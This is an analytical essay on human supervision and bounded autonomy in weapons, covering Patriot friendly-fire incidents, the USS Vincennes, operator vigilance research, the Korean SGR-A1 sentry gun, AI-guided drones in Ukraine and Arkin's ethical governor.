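During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both airmen in the Tornado.

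The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a tighter set based on Iraq's weapons might have excluded the Tornado. The jet's IFF equipment had a fault its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. The army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

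US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and said the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules were too weak.

The British report states that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, so that case is not a clear example of a weapon firing because nobody stopped it. The second case, on 2 April, is closer. Two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier. In Central Command's account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile. Each site's report made the others more confident.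 The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Hawley's account, commanders began keeping launchers on standby after the Tornado was shot down, because they wanted a second look before anything fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then created a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a launcher fires as soon as it is ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found White's aircraft.

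If Hawley is right, the shot resulted from a safeguard that commanders had improvised. With the system on standby, crews in effect had to approve a shot rather than veto it, but the order that gave approval sounded like an order to prepare. A designer could have prevented this with a separate "fire" command and a display of what "ready" would do. In both accounts, extra people added little protection because they relied on the same mistaken track. An independent check would have needed other evidence, such as the flight plans of returning aircraft.

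The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considered hindsight. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, himself a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed hits and one probable hit. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

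When real targets are rare, even a low error rate can mean that a large share of engagements are wrongful. Patriot wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in 20,000, but because there were only nine real missiles, those aircraft made up two of the 11 targets it engaged. The camp's road has the same problem. If 4,000 farm vehicles pass for every armoured car, and the robot mistakes one farm vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured car, it will fire at four farmers for every real target.

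The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which made it a poor match for this war. It recommended more operator control, better IFF and information sharing, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. After White's death, the Air Force took the more drastic step of denying Patriot crews the authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, though luckily no more came.

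The army had received warnings, including a 1992 paper by Hawley on the dangers of automated air defence. After the war, an investigator told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Instead of following it, the army had reduced crews' experience and training. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army acknowledged that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

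The army then revised its training to include similar incidents and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that the army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Officials nevertheless counted such weapons as under "positive human control" if someone was sitting at the console.

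### When people make the fatal decision

A human decision to fire can be just as wrong as an automated one. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They radioed warnings and received no answer. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, killing all 290 people aboard.

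The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed the error largely to stress and to what it called scenario fulfilment, in which the crew expected an attack and unconsciously made the evidence fit. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

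The Vincennes case weakens any argument that assumes a human decision is safer, but it does not show that automatic mode would have spared the airliner. That would have depended on the rules the crew had loaded and how they had labelled the aircraft. The ship's displays also made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing. By the earlier formula, the threshold for firing on a suspected attacker that could kill 200 sailors rises from 1% to 59% if the aircraft might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard. A default that is sensible on the open ocean may therefore be indefensible under an air route.

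Something similar happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's inquiry. The crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working properly. Others called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored or did not hear them. Both airmen ejected safely, and a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The inquiry blamed the captain's decision to fire but found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

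In the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, crews took a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy, but a fault had caused it. Changing who fires the weapon would not correct this mistake. A supervisor and an approver both need to know when an identification system has stopped working.

### How well do people monitor?

A veto depends on someone noticing a rare error after hours in which nothing goes wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

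Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied a situation closer to supervising a weapon. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, 24 volunteers carried out a simulated flying task by hand while an automated system managed the engines and sometimes failed to correct a fault. Participants caught about 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. In a further experiment, people whose only task was monitoring performed much better.

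The percentages do not carry over directly to weapons, since the volunteers were not soldiers and no lives were at stake. The comparison is still useful because a soldier who watches the road guard while answering the radio and filling in the log is in roughly the same position as the group that caught a third of the failures.

Hawley adds that a supervisor who has lost touch with the situation notices problems late, then needs more time to work out what is happening before intervening. Over months, operators also lose the skill of doing the job by hand. An army could reduce these delays by replacing the supervisor every half hour. But two people alternating through each eight-hour shift would mean six people a day for one console, which would cancel much of the saving in staff.

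### One person and many drones

Supervision becomes harder when one person watches several machines. In a 2007 study by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, participants redirected simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight to new targets. They managed up to 12 missiles reasonably well, but their performance fell with 16.

A more recent paper, *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* by Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker (2023), reports a much larger number. In American field exercises, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 ground robots and drones by choosing group manoeuvres in a virtual-reality display. Estimates of the commander's workload from body sensors often passed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions.

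This is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but vetoing its attacks is a different task. A commander can send 40 drones to search a village with one instruction, without looking at what each drone sees. Someone who supervises their attacks has to look at each target before the drone fires. If the supervisor is overloaded for a few minutes, a search may be delayed, but if the drones fire by default, any attacks in that time go ahead without anyone checking the targets.

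Suppose each armed robot announces an attack at random, once every ten minutes on average, and the supervisor needs the full ten-second warning to check one target. With 12 robots, the chance that another announcement arrives during a check is about 18%. With 40 robots it is 49%, and with 100 it is 81%. Real attacks come in clusters, so the chance would be higher at the most important moments. The swarm could announce only one attack at a time, but it would then lose much of the speed the army bought it for.

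### The sentry gun on the Korean border

The SGR-A1 resembles the robot at the road more than any air-defence system does. The South Korean company Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed it to guard the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two Koreas, and produced prototypes in 2006. The system weighs 117 kg, costs about $200,000 and can carry a machine gun. It uses heat and video cameras to find and track people. It reportedly treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and asks for an access code. If the person does not give the code, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its other weapons. An operator can override it and speak to the person through a microphone.

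Whether Samsung Techwin's gun can fire without human approval is disputed. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney wrote in a 2008 report for the US Navy that either a soldier or the robot in fully automatic mode could fire it. A company spokesman denied in 2010 that it could fire automatically at people or objects it detected. South Korea has kept the project secret, so outsiders do not know how many guns it has deployed or how they are set. The company knows its product better than outside researchers do, but it also had an obvious reason to deny that the gun could fire by itself. Its denial also does not rule out an automatic mode in an earlier version.

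If the gun has such a mode, the usual excuse for a veto is weak. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second takes about 22 minutes to cover 2 km, the reported range of the gun's sensors at night. That gives a soldier plenty of time to look, speak and decide. Even a person who sprints the last 500 metres at 5 metres per second takes 100 seconds, longer than the slower missile needs to cover 25 km. A single reviewer could fall behind in a mass assault, but an army that expects such an assault can post more reviewers.

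The access code is a poor test of who is hostile. A defecting North Korean soldier would not know it, a lost villager might panic, and a wounded man might be unable to speak. Firing because someone gave no answer repeats the mistake made with the Tornado's IFF. The supervisor would have to notice the error and press the override in time, perhaps after months in which nobody had entered the zone.

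### Answers to the code and humanitarian questions

Human supervision can satisfy both the engineers' concerns and the humanitarian ones when a weapon fires at missiles, but it does much worse when the targets are people.

| Question | Defence against missiles | Use against people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm justified and minimised? | Often, because hesitation can kill many and a correct shot usually kills nobody | Rarely, because there is normally time for approval |
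| Have designers tested and disclosed the limits? | Tests must cover crowded skies, failed IFF and bored crews | Tests must also cover surrender, injury and disguise, which are much harder to simulate |
| Do foreign civilians count fully? | Yes, if the crew turns off automatic fire near air routes and considers falling debris | No, if a civilian dies whenever the supervisor is distracted |
| Can engineers object and be heard? | Depends on the organisation, and Hawley's warning had little effect | Depends on the organisation, and secrecy makes it harder |
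| Can someone foresee and limit the effects? | Fairly well at sea, less well among friendly aircraft | Poorly, because people's behaviour and legal status change |
| Does an identifiable person judge and answer for it? | The commander who selects the mode, and the supervisor if there is time to intervene | Often only the commander, because the supervisor may never have judged the person |
| Does it avoid selecting people by sensor alone? | Yes, unless it mistakes an aircraft for a missile | No |

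CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues that UN talks should concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on the process of human control. On that view, an army should rely on a human veto wherever it leads to fewer wrongful deaths than requiring human approval. This is reasonable when the targets are missiles, though wars provide few cases from which to calculate an error rate. When the targets are people, a good record would not answer the objection to killing by sensor alone, and nobody has published such a record for the SGR-A1.

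Testing has to start early to be of much use. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents become more likely when the military hears from operators only in final tests, after the basic design is fixed. Hawley makes the same complaint about Patriot. An engineer who wants to meet the ACM code's duty to evaluate risks should therefore test a prototype with ordinary crews, let them grow bored, and then show them a false track.

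One weapon can also serve both uses. The U.S. Navy says the current Phalanx can fire at missiles and also at helicopters and small boats, which normally have people aboard. Its designers could require a person's approval to fire at any target below a certain speed and allow the veto mode only for faster ones. This would protect a fishing boat from a distracted supervisor, but not a friendly jet, which can fly as fast as some missiles. The jet's crew would still depend on working IFF and a safe corridor home.

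## Can a weapon be allowed to attack alone within fixed limits?

A supervisor's veto is of little use when an enemy has jammed the radio link or one soldier is watching forty robots. Under bounded autonomy, the weapon attacks without a supervisor, within limits that a commander sets before launch.

The gun at the camp's road may fire only at armoured vehicles between midnight and 4 a.m. To set these limits well, the officer has to know who uses the road at night, how often the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured car, and what might change before 4 a.m. The officer will be asleep by then, so the safety of farmers on the road depends on the limits.

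### Six limits and how they fail

Software enforces a limit on target type by comparing sensor readings with a target profile and keeping the gun locked unless they match closely. Requiring a closer match protects more civilians, but it also makes the weapon miss more genuine targets. The limit fails when a civilian vehicle looks military to the sensors, or when the enemy parks a decoy beside a farmhouse. It also does not cover changes in status such as surrender, since an armoured car with a white sheet hanging from its hatch may still fit the profile.

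The designer has to measure how often the software misidentifies the vehicles that local people drive, at the hours and in the weather when the gun will be active. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Repeated pictures of the same tractor are not independent trials, so a tester needs about 300 different civilian vehicles without an error to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be fairly confident that it is below 0.1%.

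A limit on area is easiest to enforce on a robot that stays put, because metal stops can keep its gun from turning towards a nearby village. A drone has to work out where it is, usually by satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or falsify. According to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, a Russian drone called the V2U instead compares what its camera sees with stored photographs of the terrain, a method that snow or heavy shelling could presumably upset. The designer must show how large the position error can become, and make the weapon disable itself before the error exceeds the margin around the permitted area. That area also has to include the places where shots land, because a heavy machine gun's bullets can fly on for kilometres after missing their target.

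A buried landmine has no time limit and can kill a farmer decades after the war. Enforcing a time limit takes only a clock, but if the clock resets when the power fails, a gun authorised for four hours may stay active for another four. The designer has to show that the gun stays locked after a restart until a person authorises it again. A time limit doesn't help if the situation changes within the permitted period, for example if a ceasefire begins at 2 a.m. Short periods reduce this danger because the authorising officer's information has less time to go out of date.

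Some weapons, such as drones that blow themselves up, can attack only once. A gun needs a counter to limit its attacks, and the counter is useless if the designer and the commander mean different things by "an attack". Two attacks might be two short bursts or two hundred rounds fired at each of two vehicles, so the counter should count rounds or warheads. An army can also launch fifty single-use drones, so the commander should set one total for the whole group.

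The ban on self-modification helps keep the tests of the other limits valid. Homeland Security News Wire distinguishes static systems, which learn from fixed data before deployment, from systems that keep learning afterwards. Test results may not hold for a weapon that has since changed itself, and an enemy could deliberately feed it misleading examples. Designers can keep the software in memory that the weapon cannot write to, and have the weapon check before it arms that the software matches a digital fingerprint of the tested version. People can still change the software. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that military institutions buy and regulate a weapon as fixed hardware, and never planned for an update that greatly expands its capabilities a week later. The army has to repeat the tests after each update that could affect targeting.

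Deactivating a weapon remotely requires a signal, but bounded autonomy is most attractive where signals do not get through. Designers therefore need a mechanism that works without a link, such as a timer or a fuse that stops working when its battery runs out. Requirements for such mechanisms can be exact. Under a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at most 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. An engineer can test a mine against those limits, but a requirement for "appropriate" human judgement provides no comparable test.

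Jamming can defeat several limits at once, because a drone that loses satellite navigation may also lose the link used to recall it. The safe design locks the weapon whenever the system cannot confirm that it is within every limit. An enemy can then disarm the weapon by preventing that confirmation, and a commander whose weapon locks repeatedly will want the feature removed.

### Why place and time can matter as much as accuracy

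Suppose an area contains 5 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones. The weapon's software detects 90% of the military vehicles and mislabels 1% of the civilian ones as military, and the weapon attacks everything labeled military. On average, it attacks 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 military vehicles and 200 × 0.01 = 2 civilian ones. About 31% of its attacks (2 of 6.5) are therefore on civilian vehicles, even though the software classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly.

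If there are *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles, the software may label a share *d* of the military vehicles and a share *f* of the civilian ones as military. The civilian share of attacks is then *Cf* / (*Cf* + *Md*), which rises as civilian vehicles become more numerous. Patriot had the same problem in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles. However, a commander on the ground can often change the number of civilian vehicles.

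| Situation | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 military, 200 civilian | 4.5 | 2 | 31% |
| Same traffic, software detects 99% of military vehicles | 4.95 | 2 | 29% |
| Same traffic, software misreads 0.1% of civilian vehicles | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Original software, 20 civilian vehicles | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Original software, 200 civilian vehicles and no military ones | 0 | 2 | 100% |

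Better detection of military vehicles hardly helps the farmers. Cutting civilian traffic to a tenth helps them as much as cutting the misreading rate to a tenth, because the formula multiplies the two. An army may be able to close a road in an afternoon, but a tenfold improvement in software could take years, and confirming it could take 3,000 test vehicles.

The result depends on several assumptions, the first being that tighter limits exclude civilians but not targets. If the officer picks a shorter period at random, military and civilian traffic fall in proportion and the share stays at 31%, although the expected number of civilian vehicles hit still drops. To improve the share, someone has to know when the farmers are at home or which track only the enemy uses.

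The calculation also assumes that the software examines each vehicle once. If every vehicle passes three times and the errors are independent, the weapon attacks about 5.9 civilian vehicles and nearly all 5 military ones, and the civilian share rises to 54%. If the software instead misclassifies the same few tractors every time, further passes add no civilian vehicles to the total attacked. Real errors probably fall between these two cases, because the software tends to misclassify tractors of the same model in the same way.

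The example sets no limit on the number of attacks. A limit of two would reduce the expected number of civilian vehicles hit from 2 to about 0.6, but each attack would be as likely as before to hit a civilian vehicle. The officer must also be right that enemy military vehicles are in the area, because if there are none, every attack is a mistake.

### Munitions that hunt radars

Israel's Harpy dives at any radar whose signal matches one in its memory. Its design meets several of the limits. It attacks once, its fuel limits how long it can search, and its target profile is unusually narrow because the frequency and timing of a radar's pulses can often identify the type of radar. A tractor emits no such pulses, so it would not match the profile. In the formula, both *f* and *C* are small.

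Harpy selects its own target, unlike an ordinary anti-radiation missile. A pilot usually fires such a missile at a radar the aircraft has already located, and the missile arrives within minutes. Harpy can spend hours searching for a radar that nobody has found.

Harpy can identify a radar by its signal but cannot detect what stands next to it. An air-defence radar transmits the same pulses in a hospital car park as in the desert. In the car park, whether an attack would be proportionate depends on the patients, whom Harpy cannot detect. Over open sea or empty country, a commander can make up for this by assessing every place where a radar might appear, but a city has far too many such places. Harpy's successor, the Harop, carries a camera and a data link so that an operator can choose the target and call off the dive, which suggests that customers also saw the value of having a person check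 the target.

### Lock-on by a person, selection by a machine

Most of the AI in Ukrainian attack drones only guides the last part of an attack, which engineers call terminal guidance. The operator locks on to a target and the software then completes the attack without a connection, according to Viktoria Kovalchuk, a spokeswoman for the Ukrainian government's defence-technology organisation Brave1, quoted by International Business Times Australia. Ukraine uses terminal guidance because its pilots were reportedly losing thousands of drones a month to jamming. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person has picked the object they will hit.

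Whether that remains true depends on what happens when the drone loses its lock on the target. Suppose an armoured car drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side. If the software then follows the most similar object in view, it has selected its own target. The designer can make the drone abandon the attack when it loses the object for more than a moment, and should test it with swaps like this one. The situation can also change after the person makes the decision. At 20 metres per second, the last 300 metres take 15 seconds, long enough for someone to walk up to the car.

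Reports often leave unclear whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The introduction to LB.ua's interview *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said its AI helps distinguish a particular target within a base, lock on and strike, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot. Without a pilot, either someone picked the target beforehand or the drone picks it on arrival, and the drone is an autonomous weapon only in the second case.

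The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airbases, raise the same question. Ukraine's Security Service said that a drone that lost its signal would follow a planned route and detonate its warhead once it reached and identified a designated target. A person chose the target if a planner had marked a particular parked bomber, but if the drone could attack any bomber on the airfield, the drone made the choice, although within limits that put few civilians at risk.

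The degree of automation does not determine who selects the target. Zavadska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* that a Ukrainian system automates 95% of the work of intercepting Russia's Shahed attack drones. According to the ministry, the operator of its interceptors chooses the target, so a person can make the decisive choice in the remaining 5%.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

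The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have gone further than terminal guidance. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the data on one was unencrypted, so specialists could view stored pictures of the terrain and code showing what kinds of objects the software was trained to attack.

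As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes, a drone without an antenna could simply be following a programmed route. The code is much better evidence of target selection, but the published accounts rely on Ukrainian specialists to interpret it. The accounts differ on where the computers were found. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* places them in the wreckage of other Russian drones, whereas Meduza cites officials who say there was one in the drone that struck the city. Officials showed reporters two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was its own, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

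Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told the newspaper that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She has also written, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, that Russia's technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. On 3 July, Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, reported a claim by a Ukrainian specialist known as Flash that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of its Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia on a large scale. That claim also comes from the Ukrainian side, but it was made three days before the deaths, so it can't have been invented to explain them. Russia was probably testing drones in Zaporizhzhia that select their own targets, and one of them probably killed the three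 people.

Whether the selection caused the deaths is less clear. The Insider reports that the drone never reached its target because it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there. A human pilot might have steered past the building or hit it too. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the software mistook a person for a propane tank.

The attack was tightly restricted by the standard of the six limits. People had apparently chosen one petrol station in a city and one kind of object to hit, and the drone could explode only once. But a petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to the fighting, and even then the attacker has to consider the people buying fuel. A propane tank looks the same whether soldiers or civilians use the gas. Limits narrow what a weapon may hit, but the commander still has to make sure that whatever remains is lawful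 to attack.

The responsibility gap is small here in principle, because whoever sent the drone to that station can answer for it. But that person can be hard to find. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. In this case an unencrypted computer helped the investigators, but Russia can easily encrypt future ones.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

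Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly attacked on their own in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar, about two years before the test became public on 10 June 2026. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who spoke to New Scientist at a press event. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drones flew to the front with a "Terminator" mode switched on and no connection to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said.

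Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian report, adds that Kokhanovskyy's company did not make the drones. There was no video of the attacks. Ukrainian crews later flew other drones over the area, saw what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and concluded from the look of the scene that the autonomous drones were responsible. That inference is plausible but far from certain, because the sector was full of ordinary attack drones.

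Even if the account of the test is right, it shows very little about how well the limits worked. The main limit seems to have been area, along with battery life and the number of drones. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area, apparently with no restriction on target type. Nobody recorded what each drone had detected before it struck, so nobody can say whether the dead soldiers were fighting, wounded or surrendering. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is more effective militarily. Ten drones for two soldiers and a truck does look like a poor result, but pilots often miss too, so without a comparison it doesn't show that human control is more effective.

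Ukrainian officials at the same event said that their rules forbid AI to make the final decision to attack a human target. That restriction is compatible with terminal guidance if the operator has already chosen the person. The rule may not last. Tom's Hardware reports that officials were talking to defence companies about relaxing it, and Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

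### Command instead of control

Some researchers think armies should stop calling any of this control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take meaningful human control to require an operator who directly oversees a system and can intervene. They find it paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then hold them to that standard, because the enemy will attack the communications link and oversight will slow down machines that the army bought for their speed. They propose instead letting machines act freely "within the bounds of the human commander's intent".

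Their model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted. A commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. For the road, the order might be "keep armoured vehicles away from the camp until dawn". Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed something stricter, control directives modelled on the documents in which patients say beforehand what doctors may do to them. Each directive would permit well-bounded actions across a range of scenarios, which comes close to bounded autonomy.

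Hepworth and colleagues deny that command leaves a responsibility gap, because people make a chain of decisions before any weapon goes into use. The objection is that none of those people can foresee the particular attack. A commander who gives a human lieutenant a broad order cannot foresee it either, but the lieutenant looks at the vehicle, judges whether attacking it is lawful, and can face a court martial for judging badly. If a machine takes the lieutenant's place, nobody makes that judgement. Hepworth and colleagues concede much of this in their table of the principles of mission command, which draws on earlier work. The table lists mutual trust as not applying to machines, and shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative as applying only in part.

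A commander needs to foresee each kind of attack the weapon might make well enough to judge them all beforehand, but need not foresee the exact victims, which artillery officers cannot do either. A commander may have enough foresight when sending Harpy over an empty stretch of sea, but not when telling a robot to keep armour away until dawn, because the robot might do so by firing at vehicles still parked in the village.

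The paper also describes machines as well suited to accepting risk because they can quantify it. A machine can compute that 4% of its attacks will hit civilians, but someone still has to decide whether 4% is tolerable. The objection stands unless the commander's directives are as strict as the six limits, in which case "command" is just another name for bounded autonomy.

### Objects and people under the seven questions

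| Question | Attacks on objects | Attacks on people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm justified and minimised? | Sometimes, if civilians are scarce and a remotely operated weapon could not do the job | Hardly ever, because the weapon cannot reliably spare those who stop fighting |
| Have designers tested and disclosed the limits? | Feasible for radars and armoured vehicles, with local traffic and jamming in the tests | Much harder, because people surrender and fall wounded in so many ways |
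| Do foreign civilians count fully? | Only if the limits really keep them away | Only if none can enter, which few commanders can guarantee for hours |
| Can engineers object and be heard? | Depends on the organisation, and engineers need to know how commanders set the limits | The same |
| Can someone foresee and limit the effects? | Fairly well at sea or in empty country for short periods, poorly in towns | The area and time, but not who will be there or what they will be doing |
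| Does an identifiable person judge and answer for it? | The commander, if a record of the limits survives | The commander answers for the release, but nobody has judged the victim |
| Does it avoid selecting people by sensor alone? | Yes, though the crew of a vehicle may die | No |

Limits on place and time help much less when the targets are people. Suppose a commander confines a drone to a trench system with no civilians in it, and the drone attacks anyone it detects. If 3 of the 20 soldiers there are too badly wounded to fight, the law protects 15% of the drone's potential victims. Shrinking the area would not spare them, because they are in the same trench as the others. A target profile that reliably excluded soldiers who are unconscious or trying to surrender would solve the problem, but nobody has demonstrated one. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is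 therefore reasonable even for weapons with strict limits on place and time.

When the targets are objects, much depends on whether the commander knows the likely consequences of the limits. An engineer can help by building an error estimate into the screen where the commander sets them. The commander would enter the expected traffic, and the screen would use the misreading rate from the tests to show how many civilian vehicles the gun is likely to hit by 4 a.m. The system would store the estimate with the commander's name. A commander who sees "about 2" may close the road first, and one who activates the gun anyway can't later claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

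## Can a weapon be built to refuse unlawful attacks?

A commander who sets limits before launch cannot foresee that an ambulance will later drive toward the target. A weapon built to refuse unlawful attacks checks each shot just before firing. Engineers can build this check into an autonomous weapon, or into a weapon that people aim, where it can block their orders.

### Arkin's ethical governor

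The best-known design is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and his students at Georgia Tech built in simulation. It sits between the software that proposes attacks and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The US Army Research Office gave the project $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM.

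Programmers give the governor prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come mostly from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking near a cultural landmark. The obligations come from the rules of engagement, an army's orders on when to use force, and might require attacks on enemy convoys in a certain zone. If *D* means that the software has identified the target with enough certainty, *P* stands for a prohibition that applies and *O* for an obligation that applies, the robot may go on to choose a weapon only if

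*D* and not (*P*₁ or *P*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …).

Holding fire is therefore the default. The robot leaves even a lawful target alone if no order covers it.

In one simulation, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs detects an enemy convoy. A hospital is to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The control software proposes an attack. The governor identifies no prohibition that protects the convoy itself and one obligation to attack it, so it searches for a proportionate way to do so.

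The governor first tries the most effective weapon, the bomb, at different release positions. It discards any position that would damage the hospital and estimates the casualties and damage from the rest. A table sets how much civilian harm is acceptable at each of five levels of military importance. If no position passes, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the drone does not fire. In this case, the governor finds a position for the bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

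The published procedure has a serious flaw in that it stops at the first weapon that passes, so it never considers whether another option would put fewer civilians at risk for an acceptable loss of effectiveness. In the simulation's invented figures, a bomb endangers civilians up to 2,000 feet away and a Hellfire only up to 20 feet. One Hellfire has a 20% chance of stopping a small convoy, so four would have about a 59% chance if their results were independent. A commander might accept those odds to spare the taxi, and the law's rule on precautions would at least require someone to consider it.

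The demonstrations tested whether the governor's logic worked when it was given correct facts. In one, based on a 2006 case in which American forces held their fire, the governor blocked an attack on fighters at a funeral. The simulation supplied the targets' identities and specified which places were protected, so the software didn't have to tell mourners from fighters in camera images. Nobody on the ground was trying to fool it, either.

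### Overriding the governor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program called the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, the operator has to read and accept each obligation and then type their name. If the governor later blocks an attack, the screen lists the rules the attack would break. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must each authorise an override, but one person can stop an attack without explaining why. The system sends a record of any override to military lawyers and international authorities.

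Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override, so that the system can err only by not firing.

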